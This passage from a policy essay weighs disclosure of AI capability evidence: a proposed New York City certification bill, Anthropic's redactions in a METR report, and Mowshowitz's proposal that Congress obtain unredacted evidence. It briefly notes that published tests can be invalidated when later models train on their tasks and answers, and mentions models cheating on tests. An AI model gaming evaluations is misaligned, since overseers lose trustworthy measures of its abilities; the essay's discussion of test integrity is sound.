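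A bill proposed in New York City would apply directly to capability claims. As Voss describes it, the bill would make it unlawful to deploy an AI model without third-party certification that covers task performance as well as safety, privacy and unequal effects on different groups. The bill would have to specify which tasks, a question the Illinois law mostly avoids. Certifying "task performance" makes sense for software that reads eye photographs, but a certificate for a general-purpose model would mean very little unless it named each approved use.

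### The developers' case against disclosure

Frontier developers have better reasons for secrecy than most clinical vendors had. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding this information protects Anthropic's business, but there is also a safety argument for it. Brinsa notes that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. If fast progress is dangerous, publishing what sped it up would add to the danger. Epic could not have made this argument about its sepsis model, because a rival that copied the model would at worst have produced another alert that performed poorly.

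A vendor's most convincing evidence may also be its most sensitive. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview model improved faster than expected, the company attributed the gains to human researchers and not to AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic calling its interviews with those researchers its most direct evidence but also "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly".

Publishing a test can also invalidate it, because later models may train on the tasks and answers, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI therefore recommends having experts write tasks privately and trained people mark the answers, though it admits that this takes a lot of resources. Medical researchers rarely have this problem, because publishing a sepsis test doesn't change patients' results on it.

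Stricter demands might also reduce access. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting a report at all.

These arguments justify keeping training methods and test questions secret, but not leaving out the number of tasks, the exclusions, the version, the tools or the margin of error, because none of these would normally help a competitor build a better model or help a model cheat. Nearly everything in the table for OpenAI's claim is a detail like these. Cost is also a weaker excuse for omitting them, since a company that has run a test already knows how many tasks were in it.

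For evidence that really is sensitive, Mowshowitz suggests that Congress use its legal power to demand the unredacted METR report. Officials could then judge whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions, and competitors would not see it. The European system for medical devices already works similarly. Customers would still have to rely on the published figures, so developers would also need to publish the basic facts about their tests.
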